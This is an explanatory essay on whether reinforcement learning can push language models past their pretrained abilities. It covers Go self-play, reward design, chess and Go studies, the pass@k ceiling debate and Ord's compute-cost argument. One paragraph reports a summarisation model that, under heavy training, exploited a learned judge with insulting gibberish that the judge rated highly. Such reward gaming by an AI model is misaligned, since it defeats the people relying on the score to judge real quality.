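Self-play in Go depends on an exact score, and even Go's rules had to be adjusted to provide one. Human players stop when they agree which stones are dead, often long before play has confirmed it. Programs use Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer score any final position without judgment. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who recently rebuilt AlphaGo with current tools, explains the difference in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, a position that any strong player would call won for Black can count partly for White until Black captures the dead white stones, so programs play on to the end.

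Proof checkers are the nearest equivalent for language models. They accept a proof only if every step follows, however long or strange the proof is. But a person or program must first state the problem in a formal language, and most mathematics is written in ordinary prose. Unit tests for code are less strict. They run a program only on chosen inputs, so a wrong program can pass if the tests miss the inputs on which it fails. Checking only the final answer to a mathematics problem has a similar weakness, because a model can guess the right number from small cases.

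For most other work, the score comes from people or from another model trained to predict their ratings. DeepSeek did not use learned judges to train R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, because the model might learn to exploit them. The discussion under Hoogland's post gives an example from older work on summaries, in which a 28-year-old had asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. After light training against a learned judge, the model summarised the question in natural English, but after much heavier training it produced a misspelled, insulting jumble. The judge scored such summaries highly, while human raters gave them low scores. The usual remedy is to penalise the model for moving too far from its original version, which also limits how much it can learn.

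Silver and Sutton propose basing rewards on the results of a model's actions. Someone who has eaten a cake, for example, can judge the recipe better than someone who has only read it. A health assistant's reward might depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results. The user would set the general goal, and a neural network would decide how to combine the measurements, adjusting the combination in response to the user's feedback.

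Rewarding a system for measured results would let it find methods that a human judge would have rejected. But those measurements wouldn't be as exact as the score in Go. A tutor can raise exam results just by drilling students on old papers, and a network that combines several measurements is a learned judge that a model might exploit. The results also arrive late and depend on many things besides the system's advice.

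Go has an exact simulator as well as an exact score, so a program can try a move, see the consequences and take it back. A language model writing code can similarly run it in an isolated environment and start again if it fails. Nothing comparable exists for a negotiation or a new drug. Silver and Sutton suggest that systems could learn a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. Sutton has since stressed how hard that is. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed hold that the world is far more complex than any simulator or agent, so a system has to keep correcting its approximations.

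### Search and the number of possible moves

A Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, and AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move it played, so it could return to the good moves hundreds of times and average the results. Its value network let it stop a simulation after a few moves instead of playing to the end of the game. Jang thinks both features made tree search unusually well suited to Go.

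Language models often have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens. Most tokens are very unlikely at any given point, but a single token is rarely a meaningful step. If a step is a whole sentence or paragraph, the number of alternatives is practically unlimited, and Jang points out that a search like AlphaGo's would almost never visit the same step twice. AlphaGo's formula for choosing moves compares how often the search has tried each one, so it offers little guidance when every count is one. The formula might also favour steps that are obviously correct but bring the solution no closer.

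Search depth is also a problem. A network can learn to judge a half-finished Go game from millions of finished ones, but it is much harder to train one to tell whether a half-finished proof needs one more line or is impossible to complete. Jang thinks search may suit mathematics better than business negotiations, because in mathematics it is possible to go back and try another branch. He does not rule out a return of tree search for language models.

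Long reasoning partly serves the same purpose. A model tries an approach, detects that it fails, and returns to an earlier point, all in one continuous text. DeepSeek trained R1 to work this way without tree search, by checking the model's answers to decide which attempts to reinforce. This encouraged optimists because a simple method had worked where many researchers expected to need a complicated one.

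But reinforcement learning teaches a language model much less per attempt than it taught Zero. In a Go game of 200 moves, Zero's search supplied 200 sets of improved move probabilities, one for every position. A reasoning attempt of 14,000 tokens produces one reward, and if that reward only marks the answer right or wrong, it carries at most one bit of information.

Developers can find a better teacher without tree search. Jang describes one method from programs that play the video games StarCraft and Dota, where searching ahead is impractical. The developer trains a specialist only to beat one fixed, strong opponent, then repeats this for other opponents. The main network learns from what these specialists would do instead of from search. A language model could learn from specialists in the same way, and Kimi K2's developers did use in-house specialists to write training responses. The gain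 lasts only as long as someone can train specialists that are better than the general model, which requires good rewards in each field.

### An opponent that keeps pace

When a Go program plays itself, its opponent improves at the same rate, so it wins half its games however strong it becomes. A fixed set of problems gets easier for a language model as the model improves, until most of the problems are useless for training.

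If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, it gets every attempt right in about 19% of groups of 16 attempts, and it learns nothing from those groups. At a 99% success rate, the share rises to 85%. Developers therefore need a steady supply of harder problems.

People can write new problems, but slowly. Developers also build environments from existing material, as the Kimi Team did by turning GitHub bug reports into tasks with tests. The supply of such material is large but finite, and it reflects what human programmers have found difficult so far.

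A model can also write its own problems, which sounds most like self-play. But if it writes a question it cannot solve, a wrong answer may earn a reward because the model judges it correct. Some problems avoid this because they are hard to solve but easy to create with a known answer. For example, a program can multiply two large prime numbers and ask the model to recover them, though this practice might teach little besides factoring. Formal mathematics offers more variety, since a proof checker can judge a proof of a statement that nobody has proved before, but the system still needs a way to choose statements worth proving.

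Ordinary text could be an almost endless source of problems for reinforcement learning. The model would reason before guessing the next word, and the text would supply the answer. Supporters say this might make reinforcement learning as broad as pretraining. But it would use vastly more computation per word, and critics reply that if the aim is to predict words, a larger model with ordinary pretraining would do it with less computation. The idea is more attractive if good text runs out before computation does.

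### The cost of practice

AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in its 40-day training run. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, puts Zero's training at 3 × 10^23 operations, or about 10^16 per game. That is about ten times as much computation as a 14,000-token attempt by Kimi K2, which takes about 10^15 operations, counting two per active parameter for each token generated. A model with a trillion active parameters would need about 3 × 10^16 for an attempt of the same length, only three times as much as a game.

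These figures leave out a lot. Generating text one token at a time uses chips less efficiently than evaluating Go positions in large batches, and an agent working on software may generate far more than 14,000 tokens. Still, Go's bigger advantage seems to be how much a system learns from each game, followed by how quickly the result arrives.

Waiting for results could take up most of the training time on longer tasks. A developer running 10,000 hour-long tasks at once could collect 29 million attempts in about four months. If each task took a day, it would need almost eight years. A laboratory experiment can take months and needs equipment as well as computers. Language models may need far fewer attempts because they start with a great deal of knowledge, but Zero's style of learning becomes impractical well before tasks take as long as a human research project.

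Practice costs less when a strong teacher already exists. Jang had about $10,000 of donated computing and spent roughly $3,000 of it on his final training run. He trained a strong Go program against KataGo and was still testing whether he could do without it. Someone catching up with a leading language model can also learn from that model's output. The company with the best model has no such teacher, so Jang's spending is a poor guide to what the next advance will cost.

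### Teaching language models chess

Chess and Go have exact rules and clear results, so they are useful for testing whether the language model itself is the obstacle. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. Given each position in standard notation and a list of legal moves, the model reasoned in text and chose a move.

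Hwang and colleagues tried two kinds of reward. The simpler one gave 1 for the correct move and 0 for all others. The second was a separate chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move, so a decent move earned more than a blunder. This network solved 95.4% of puzzles itself and had 270 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smallest language model in the study.

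The graded reward generally worked better. With the simple one, two of the three models failed to learn at all. But every model levelled off at 25% to 30% of puzzles solved, whereas specialised chess models rated 1,800 Elo, a strong club standard, solve 66.5%. Hwang and colleagues also trained two of the models on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 before the reinforcement learning. Those models wrote fuller explanations, but neither solved more puzzles than before, and one solved fewer.

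The researchers also tested how well the original models understood chess. Given a position and up to five moves, none of the models ever wrote down the resulting position correctly. On puzzles with only two moves to choose from, their best score was 53.7%, barely above chance. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models lacked basic knowledge of chess from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning alone may not be able to supply it.

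The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, though it is plausible. The position test is strict, since one misplaced piece makes the whole answer wrong. The models were small, the training set was tiny by the standards of game programs, and the models didn't play whole games against themselves. Language models can learn chess from more data. ChessLLM, which Hwang and colleagues mention, reached 1,788 Elo without search after fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens of complete games.

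### Teaching language models Go

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, supplied the missing knowledge before they began reinforcement learning. They took over 10 million positions from games by strong amateurs and professionals, and had KataGo list its preferred moves, with likely continuations and winning chances for each. They used templates to turn this into text that went through the candidate moves and chose one. They then fine-tuned open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on these texts, together with 100,000 pieces of Go commentary and long worked reasoning from mathematics and code.

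In that stage, the model reasoned freely, named a move and estimated the chance of winning. The reward was up to 1 for KataGo's first choice, up to 0.8 for the second or third, and up to 0.6 for the rest of the top ten, with deductions for a poor estimate. The finished models, called LoGos, were then tested on 1,000 positions, and a move counted as correct if it was among KataGo's candidates.

| Model | Correct moves |
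|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, the base model for the smaller LoGos | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| KataGo version imitating beginners | 67.4% |
| KataGo version imitating top amateurs and professionals | 87.8% |
| LoGos, 7 billion parameters | 88.1% |
| LoGos, 32 billion parameters | 88.6% |

Fine-tuning alone brought the models to between 60% and 70%, and reinforcement learning added roughly 20 points. When Ma and colleagues skipped the Go fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to ordinary instruction-trained and reasoning models, none reached even the beginners' score. The 7-billion-parameter model also stayed below 50% after reinforcement learning when its fine-tuning texts gave only the best move, without analysis.

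This result is much more encouraging than the chess one. The models learned Go without losing their general skills. The 7-billion-parameter LoGos scored 93.2% on a standard mathematics test, slightly above the ordinary instruction-trained version of the same model. The models acquired their knowledge of Go after pretraining, through supervised fine-tuning, so a gap in pretraining need not be permanent. That matters as much to the question of how much post-training can add as the 20 points from reinforcement learning.

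Still, Ma and colleagues are generous in calling LoGos's play "professional level". The test accepts any of several good moves, and a program that imitates beginners passes two thirds of it. A player who makes an excellent move seven times out of eight can lose badly because of the eighth. Strong amateurs who reviewed a sample of LoGos's answers approved 96.5% of the moves but only a little over half of the explanations, so the written reasoning is not a reliable account of why a move is good.

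The Go study also didn't test self-play. KataGo annotated the examples and set the rewards, and rewarding a model for agreeing with KataGo doesn't train it to play better than KataGo. The chess study relied on an outside teacher too. Together, the studies suggest that reinforcement learning can add a lot once a language model has learned the basics, but little before then. They don't establish whether a language model could surpass its teachers as AlphaGo did, and both used models far smaller than a trillion parameters.

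### AlphaGo Zero and learning without human data

AlphaGo Zero beat Master without any human games, and some of the strongest believers in reinforcement learning conclude that human data limits a system and can be dropped. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* reports that he compared human data to a fossil fuel, which provided a shortcut, and systems that teach themselves to a renewable fuel. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. Investors have taken the idea seriously; *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company was valued at $5 billion by September 2026.

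Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital reports that he thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and that he and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their objection to synthetic data seems to conflict with the hope that language models will improve by training on their own best answers.

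So two of the most prominent advocates of reinforcement learning do not necessarily advocate more post-training. In their 2025 essay, they were more favorable to language models and treated DeepSeek's work as an early sign of the change they wanted. But if their newer companies succeed with systems that rely little on human text, that would be little evidence of how much further a trillion-parameter language model can improve.

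AlphaGo Zero's route is also harder to follow in language for a practical reason. Two Go programs that play at random still produce a winner, so Zero could learn something from its first games. A language model with random weights produces random tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, its chance of producing a particular five-token answer is one in 10^25. In practice, every attempt would fail, so the model would have no successes to learn from.

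Pretraining solves that problem by making some early attempts succeed. Without it, a language model would need another way to get from random output to its first correct answer, perhaps by training on a long series of much easier tasks.

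## The view that pretraining sets the ceiling

Reinforcement learning for a language model has to start from answers that the pretrained model can already produce. According to the second view in the debate, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes the correct answers among these more likely but adds few or no new ones. If that is right, more pretraining or a stronger teacher could raise a trillion-parameter model's ceiling, but more training on its own attempts could not.

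"Could not produce" needs a definition. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so in principle it can produce any text, including proofs nobody has found. The claim makes sense only with a limit on the number of attempts, so researchers test it with pass@k at a large k.

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, so its pass@1 is 1%. Its chance of solving a given problem within 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 0.92, so its pass@256 is about 92%. Reinforcement learning then produces a model that always solves 85 of the problems and never solves the other 15, so its pass@k is 85% for every k. The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 189 attempts.

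### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in real models. For mathematics, they used the open Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion. They compared each base model with a version that other researchers had trained by RLVR. The models had up to 1,024 attempts per problem on six tests, ranging from school word problems to the AIME competition. The trained models led with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models overtook them on every test somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems at k = 128. The researchers found the same pattern in coding and visual mathematics, although the starting models there had already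 been fine-tuned to some extent.

Yue and colleagues also tracked the change during training. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and held back another 821 for testing.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
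| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps raised pass@1 on the test problems by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The model had probably overtrained by then. 450 steps of 128 problems each go through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times, and pass@1 kept rising on those problems long after it had nearly stopped rising on the test problems. Some of the later drop in pass@256 may therefore come from the small training set rather than from RLVR itself.

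On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a block of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. Their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. For two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the likelier of the base model's own solutions. Two problems are a small sample, and an average can hide a rare step. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one idea to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, the base model would almost never write that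 solution, yet the idea raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k. So the proposed ceiling applies to a model learning from its own attempts, and post-training with a stronger teacher can raise it.

### Problems gained and problems lost

A model's overall pass@k score can stay the same after training even if it solves ten new problems and fails ten it used to solve. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the problems that only the trained model solved and those that only its starting model solved. They allowed 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per problem on most tests, and up to 16,384 on some puzzles.

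Two of the six main comparisons in *The Invisible Leash* used models from ProRL, an Nvidia project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. Training usually penalizes a model for moving away from the original model. ProRL periodically starts measuring that movement from the current model instead, so the model can keep changing. Its developers argued in May 2025 that RLVR can considerably expand reasoning in fields where the starting model is weak. Four of the eight people who wrote *The Invisible Leash* had also worked on ProRL, so they were testing a project they had helped develop.

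| Trained model | Parameters | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 | 1.5 billion | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, version 2 | 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

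Every model lost more problems than it gained. But both models solved most of the problems, and there were very large improvements on some of these. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, in which linked points must have different colours, ProRL raised success on one attempt from 12% to 96%, though both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% on one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024.

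The gains partly support ProRL's developers. Of the 48 problems that version 2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics, and on three kinds of puzzle version 1 was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. Longer training added some new abilities, but it mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

ProRL started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's solutions. It was therefore not strictly a base model, and any ceiling that Wu and colleagues measured there was partly due to distillation. Such results concern whatever model reinforcement learning starts from, so "pretraining sets the ceiling" is too strong a summary of them.

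Wu and colleagues also compared two kinds of post-training, using the same 7-billion-parameter base model and the same mathematics dataset. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher on pass@1, with 40.8% against 36.0% for supervised fine-tuning. With 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement-learning model only 55.1%. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on solutions it did not write, which may be why it increased the share of problems the model could solve.

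### Why a model loses solutions it had

RLVR can make a model worse at problems it could already solve, which is odd because RLVR rewards correct answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which was already instruction-tuned, on 48,000 mathematics problems. In a second run on Qwen, they added 5,000 coding problems.

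The second run raised Qwen's pass@1 on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, from 19.7% to 31.6%. But given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 228 of the 377 problems, while the base model solved 238. The trained model solved 12 problems that the base model hadn't, but lost 22 that it had. One of the lost problems asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model got it right in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and in at least one of these it sorted the list first, which makes the sum quick to compute. The trained model never got it right because every program it wrote ran out of time. On one of the 12 newly solved problems, about switching on lamps, the number of correct attempts rose from 0 to 74.

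A fall from 375 successes to zero isn't sampling noise. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that RLVR just makes each problem's existing solutions more likely. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training strengthens the strategies that work on the training problems, and that the change carries over to other problems whether or not it helps there. They describe an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. With a single training problem x, the probability of using strategy z on another problem x′ changes as

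new(z | x′) ∝ old(z | x′) × [new(z | x) / old(z | x)]^c

where c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. With many training problems, their factors multiply.

Suppose a model initially chooses strategy A 20% of the time and strategy B 80% of the time, both on a training problem and on a second problem it never practices. Only A works on the training problem, and training raises its share there to 98%. If c is 0.5, A's share on the second problem rises from 20% to about 78%. The model therefore improves on the second problem if A also works there. If only B works there, the model's chance of choosing a working strategy falls from 80% to about 22%.

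This explains gains and losses without any new strategies. But the model assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it could not have represented a new one. Cheng and colleagues looked for new strategies separately. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions before the mathematics training and 16 after it, and had another language model label the strategies used. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers. For one coding question, all 16 base answers compared positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. Sixteen answers are too few to call such a strategy new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

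### Effects outside mathematics

If training shifts a model's general preference among strategies, training on mathematics should help with some other tasks and harm others, and models with different initial preferences should respond differently to the same problems. Cheng and colleagues' results fit both predictions. The table gives scores on some of their tests before and after training on mathematics alone.

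| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, mathematics | 75.5% | 87.4% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, coding | 29.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| ACPBench, planning | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| ToolUse, calling software tools | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |
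| HaluEval, spotting false answers | 35.8% | 29.1% | 61.2% | 60.2% |

Across the 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen gained on eight and lost on six, while Gemma gained on four and lost on ten. Some losses reflect habits more than knowledge. In one ToolUse example, Qwen's base model made the one correct call the task required. The trained model made the same call, but then simulated further conversation and repeated the call, which the test counts as a failure.

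Supervised fine-tuning had larger effects in both directions. Cheng and colleagues trained the same two models on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. Qwen's score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.3% to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% after reinforcement learning. But its coding score fell from 29.4% to 18.8%, and its score of zero on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test, suggests that it had stopped giving answers in the required form. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics. Training on a stronger model's solutions can therefore improve a model well beyond what reinforcement learning achieves, but with greater losses on other tasks.

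### Where reinforcement learning seems to add something

The best cases for the optimists are tasks that the starting model hardly ever completes. One is BoxNet, a planning puzzle that is among ProRL's successes. Cheng and colleagues found that training Qwen on mathematics raised its pass@1 on BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Adding the coding problems brought pass@1,024 to 67%. The trained Qwen models beat the starting model at every number of attempts tested. Training had the reverse of its usual effect on Gemma, lowering pass@1 from 9.1% to 7.3% and raising pass@1,024 from 16% to 30%.

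Wu and colleagues suggest that training helps with such puzzles by combining skills the model already has but can't yet use together reliably. Suppose a solution takes 20 operations and the model gets each right 60% of the time. It succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the reliability of each operation to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. It has learned no new operation, but for practical purposes it can now solve a puzzle it couldn't solve before.

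They also offer a more mundane explanation, that the starting model often produces a usable answer in a form that the checker rejects. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and wrote code to accept the most common variants, but ProRL still kept its lead on the three puzzles. Formatting therefore probably doesn't explain the whole lead, though it could explain part of it.

Nobody can be sure which combinations of skills a model trained on the web has already seen. Researchers can get around this by choosing the pretraining data themselves. In a talk at NeurIPS 2025, Yue and colleagues pointed to a December 2025 study by Zhang, Neubig and a different Yue that did this, using pretraining problems that needed between 2 and 10 operations. They concluded from it that reinforcement learning should use problems at the edge of what the model can do, and proposed varied training data that would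 let a model learn skills gradually and combine them. The ceiling therefore depends partly on the choice of training problems, and poor results from long training on problems that are too easy or too hard could easily be mistaken for a limit of the method.

### What a large k can't settle

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k even on AIME, where the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the correct answer to a given problem within 1,024 attempts, and a nearly 100% chance within 8,192. Wu and colleagues compared models on AIME 2024 at 8,192 attempts and found 93.3% for the starting model and 83.3% for ProRL. Language models don't guess evenly, but lucky guesses still make comparisons at that many attempts poor evidence by themselves. Qwen's base model scored 100% on GPQA-Diamond at 1,024 attempts, but that test is multiple-choice,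 so the score is no evidence of the model's knowledge of science.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On the school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Lucky guesses therefore don't seem to explain the base model's advantage, although these are very small samples. The curves also cross on coding problems, where lucky guesses are rare. Other researchers count an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that RLVR looks better by that measure.

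Luck also affects which problems count as lost. In the AIME results of Cheng and colleagues, Qwen's mathematics training lowered the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 27 to 25 on the 2024 competition and raised it from 23 to 25 on the 2025 one. Before the training, the model had solved one of the two lost problems three times and the other once. After the training, it solved one of the two gained problems 24 times and the other once. Three of these four changes could easily reverse if someone repeated the experiment. Even a problem with no success in 1,024 attempts may have a success rate of up to about 0.3%.

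Many useful tasks would also take more attempts to solve than a researcher can run. A 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million success requires about 3 million attempts. Kimi K2 uses roughly 10^15 operations for a 14,000-token attempt, so a single problem would take 3 × 10^21 operations, and 1,000 such problems would take about as much computation as K2's whole pretraining. For long pieces of software work, the base model may fail at every k that researchers can test. The curves then never cross, and pass@k can't distinguish a skill that was present but extremely rare from one that was absent.

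The most serious objection to applying this view to trillion-parameter models is that the published tests used much smaller ones. In their talk, Yue and colleagues extended the comparison to models of 72 billion parameters and added a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a much stronger reasoning model whose size they did not give. Their conclusion held in both cases, but they presented no result for a model known to have a trillion parameters.

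The effect of model size is unclear. In the counts by Wu and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter models lost 6% to 7% of the problems their starting model could solve, while the 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1%. Larger models may keep more of their abilities through training, but the training methods also differed. There was also little left to gain, since the starting model for the 14-billion-parameter AceReason-Nemotron already solved every AIME 2025 problem within 4,096 attempts. A fair test at a trillion parameters would need problems that the base model rarely solves and whose answers it can't guess.

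### What follows if there is a ceiling

The strict claim, that RLVR adds nothing, is wrong for some tasks. The lamp problem and BoxNet are fairly clear exceptions. A weaker claim, that most of the improvement comes from problems the starting model could already solve sometimes, is well supported for models of up to a few tens of billions of parameters. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and hope that larger training runs, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment will do more.

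Even if pretraining set a fixed ceiling, post-training would still have a lot of room to improve models. After 450 steps, the model in their training run solved 28% of the test problems in one attempt, while its base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts. All six reinforcement-learning algorithms they tried left this gap at more than 40 points. In the longest runs by Cheng and colleagues, pass@1 had not clearly levelled off either. When they extended training from 200 to 350 steps, the scores of the model trained only on mathematics kept rising by roughly the same amount for each doubling of computation, though the model trained on mathematics and code showed signs of flattening.

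The less often a model succeeded before post-training, the less it matters whether we say that training added an ability or uncovered one. If a model used to give the right answer once in a million attempts and now gives it reliably, users can get an answer that they could not practically have got by sampling the original model.

But RLVR is unlikely to achieve that in one step, because it learns only from the successes it encounters. With 16 attempts at a problem, a model with a 1% success rate gets at least one right about 15% of the time. With a success rate of one in a million, it would need about 62,500 groups of 16 attempts to get one success. The practical limit on training is therefore much lower than the one pass@1,024 measures.

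Repeated rounds of practice could raise that limit. If, for illustration, each round on problems at the edge of a model's ability made it ten times as likely to solve somewhat harder ones, four rounds would raise a one-in-a-million chance of success to 1%, which is high enough for direct training to work. In the BoxNet result, a modest example of this effect, training on mathematics made the model about two and a half times as likely to solve a puzzle it hadn't practised. Optimists have a similar loop in mind when they propose training each model on the previous model's best answers.

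The rounds can build on one another only if the model keeps the rare solutions that later rounds will need. When Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through a 300-step run, the number of olympiad problems gained fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. On AIME 2025, the model had gained more problems than it had lost partway through training, but had lost more than it had gained by the end. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved somewhat but stayed below the base model's. They also suggest restoring variety with supervised fine-tuning before the next stage of reinforcement learning. That is easiest for a developer who has a stronger model to provide training examples.

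## The view that reinforcement learning will soon cost too much

Repeated practice could keep working and still become unaffordable, if each further gain takes much more computation than the last. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, made this case in a series of essays in autumn 2025. He accepts that reinforcement learning has improved language models, and that in games it has taken programs well past human level. His objection is to the price, which he estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*

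### Two charts from OpenAI

Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. One plots accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. With about 100 times as much RL compute, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66%. With about 100 times as much inference compute, it rose from about 20% to 80%. Ord finds that this gain from inference compute is typical of several other models and tests.

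Within each chart, every tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of percentage points. Ord reads the RL line as half as steep as the inference line, so going from 20% to 80% would take two tenfold increases in inference compute (100 times as much) but four in RL compute (10,000 times as much). By the same rule, ten times as much RL compute raises the score about as much as three times as many reasoning tokens.

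Ord checked this against later OpenAI models. A chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, shows AIME accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold over the two models' training. With about ten times o1's RL compute, o3 needed about a third as many tokens to match o1's scores, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on a coding test and a science test. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether there was one, so the comparison can't confirm the rule.

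Ord then compares RL with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute. Two earlier studies estimated that matching the gain from 100 times as much training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, matching the gain from one GPT generation would take a million times as much RL compute.

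The 1,000,000 figure is much less reliable than the 10,000 figure. One of the two studies used board games, and squaring the inference figure to get the RL figure also magnifies any error. If the inference figure were 300 instead of 1,000, the RL figure would fall from 1,000,000 to 90,000.

### Why the early gains were cheap

RL compute started from almost nothing, so developers could multiply it many times without spending much more in total. If RL uses r times as much compute as pretraining, then a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by

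(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Total training compute multiplies by |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 9.2 |

The gain in capability may be the same in every row, but in the last row the developer's cost rises almost tenfold. Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He calculated that another millionfold increase for xAI's Grok 4, which trained on 200,000 GPUs, would require a million data centres of that size and five years of the world's electricity.

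He still expected "another jump or two" in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, from 10 or 100 times as much RL compute. After that, he thinks, RL can no longer be scaled up cheaply. In the October version of the essay, he had allowed for only one jump, from a tenfold increase.

### How well the charts support the numbers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). One of its objections is that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes. Ord's November version partly answers this by reproducing a copy of the charts on which OpenAI had marked the relative amounts of compute. Those marks confirm the hundredfold range, but the absolute amounts are still secret.

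Another possible problem is that accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the lines must flatten eventually. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), allow for this by giving more weight to a percentage point gained near either end of the scale. The table shows how much RL compute must increase to raise accuracy from 20% to 80%, calculated with both measures from the scores Ord reports.

| Chart | Using percentage points | Using log-odds |
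|---|---|---|
| o1: 33% to 66% with 100 times the compute | 4,300 times | 11,000 times |
| o1 and o3: 26% to 88% with 10,000 times the compute | 7,400 times | 4,500 times |

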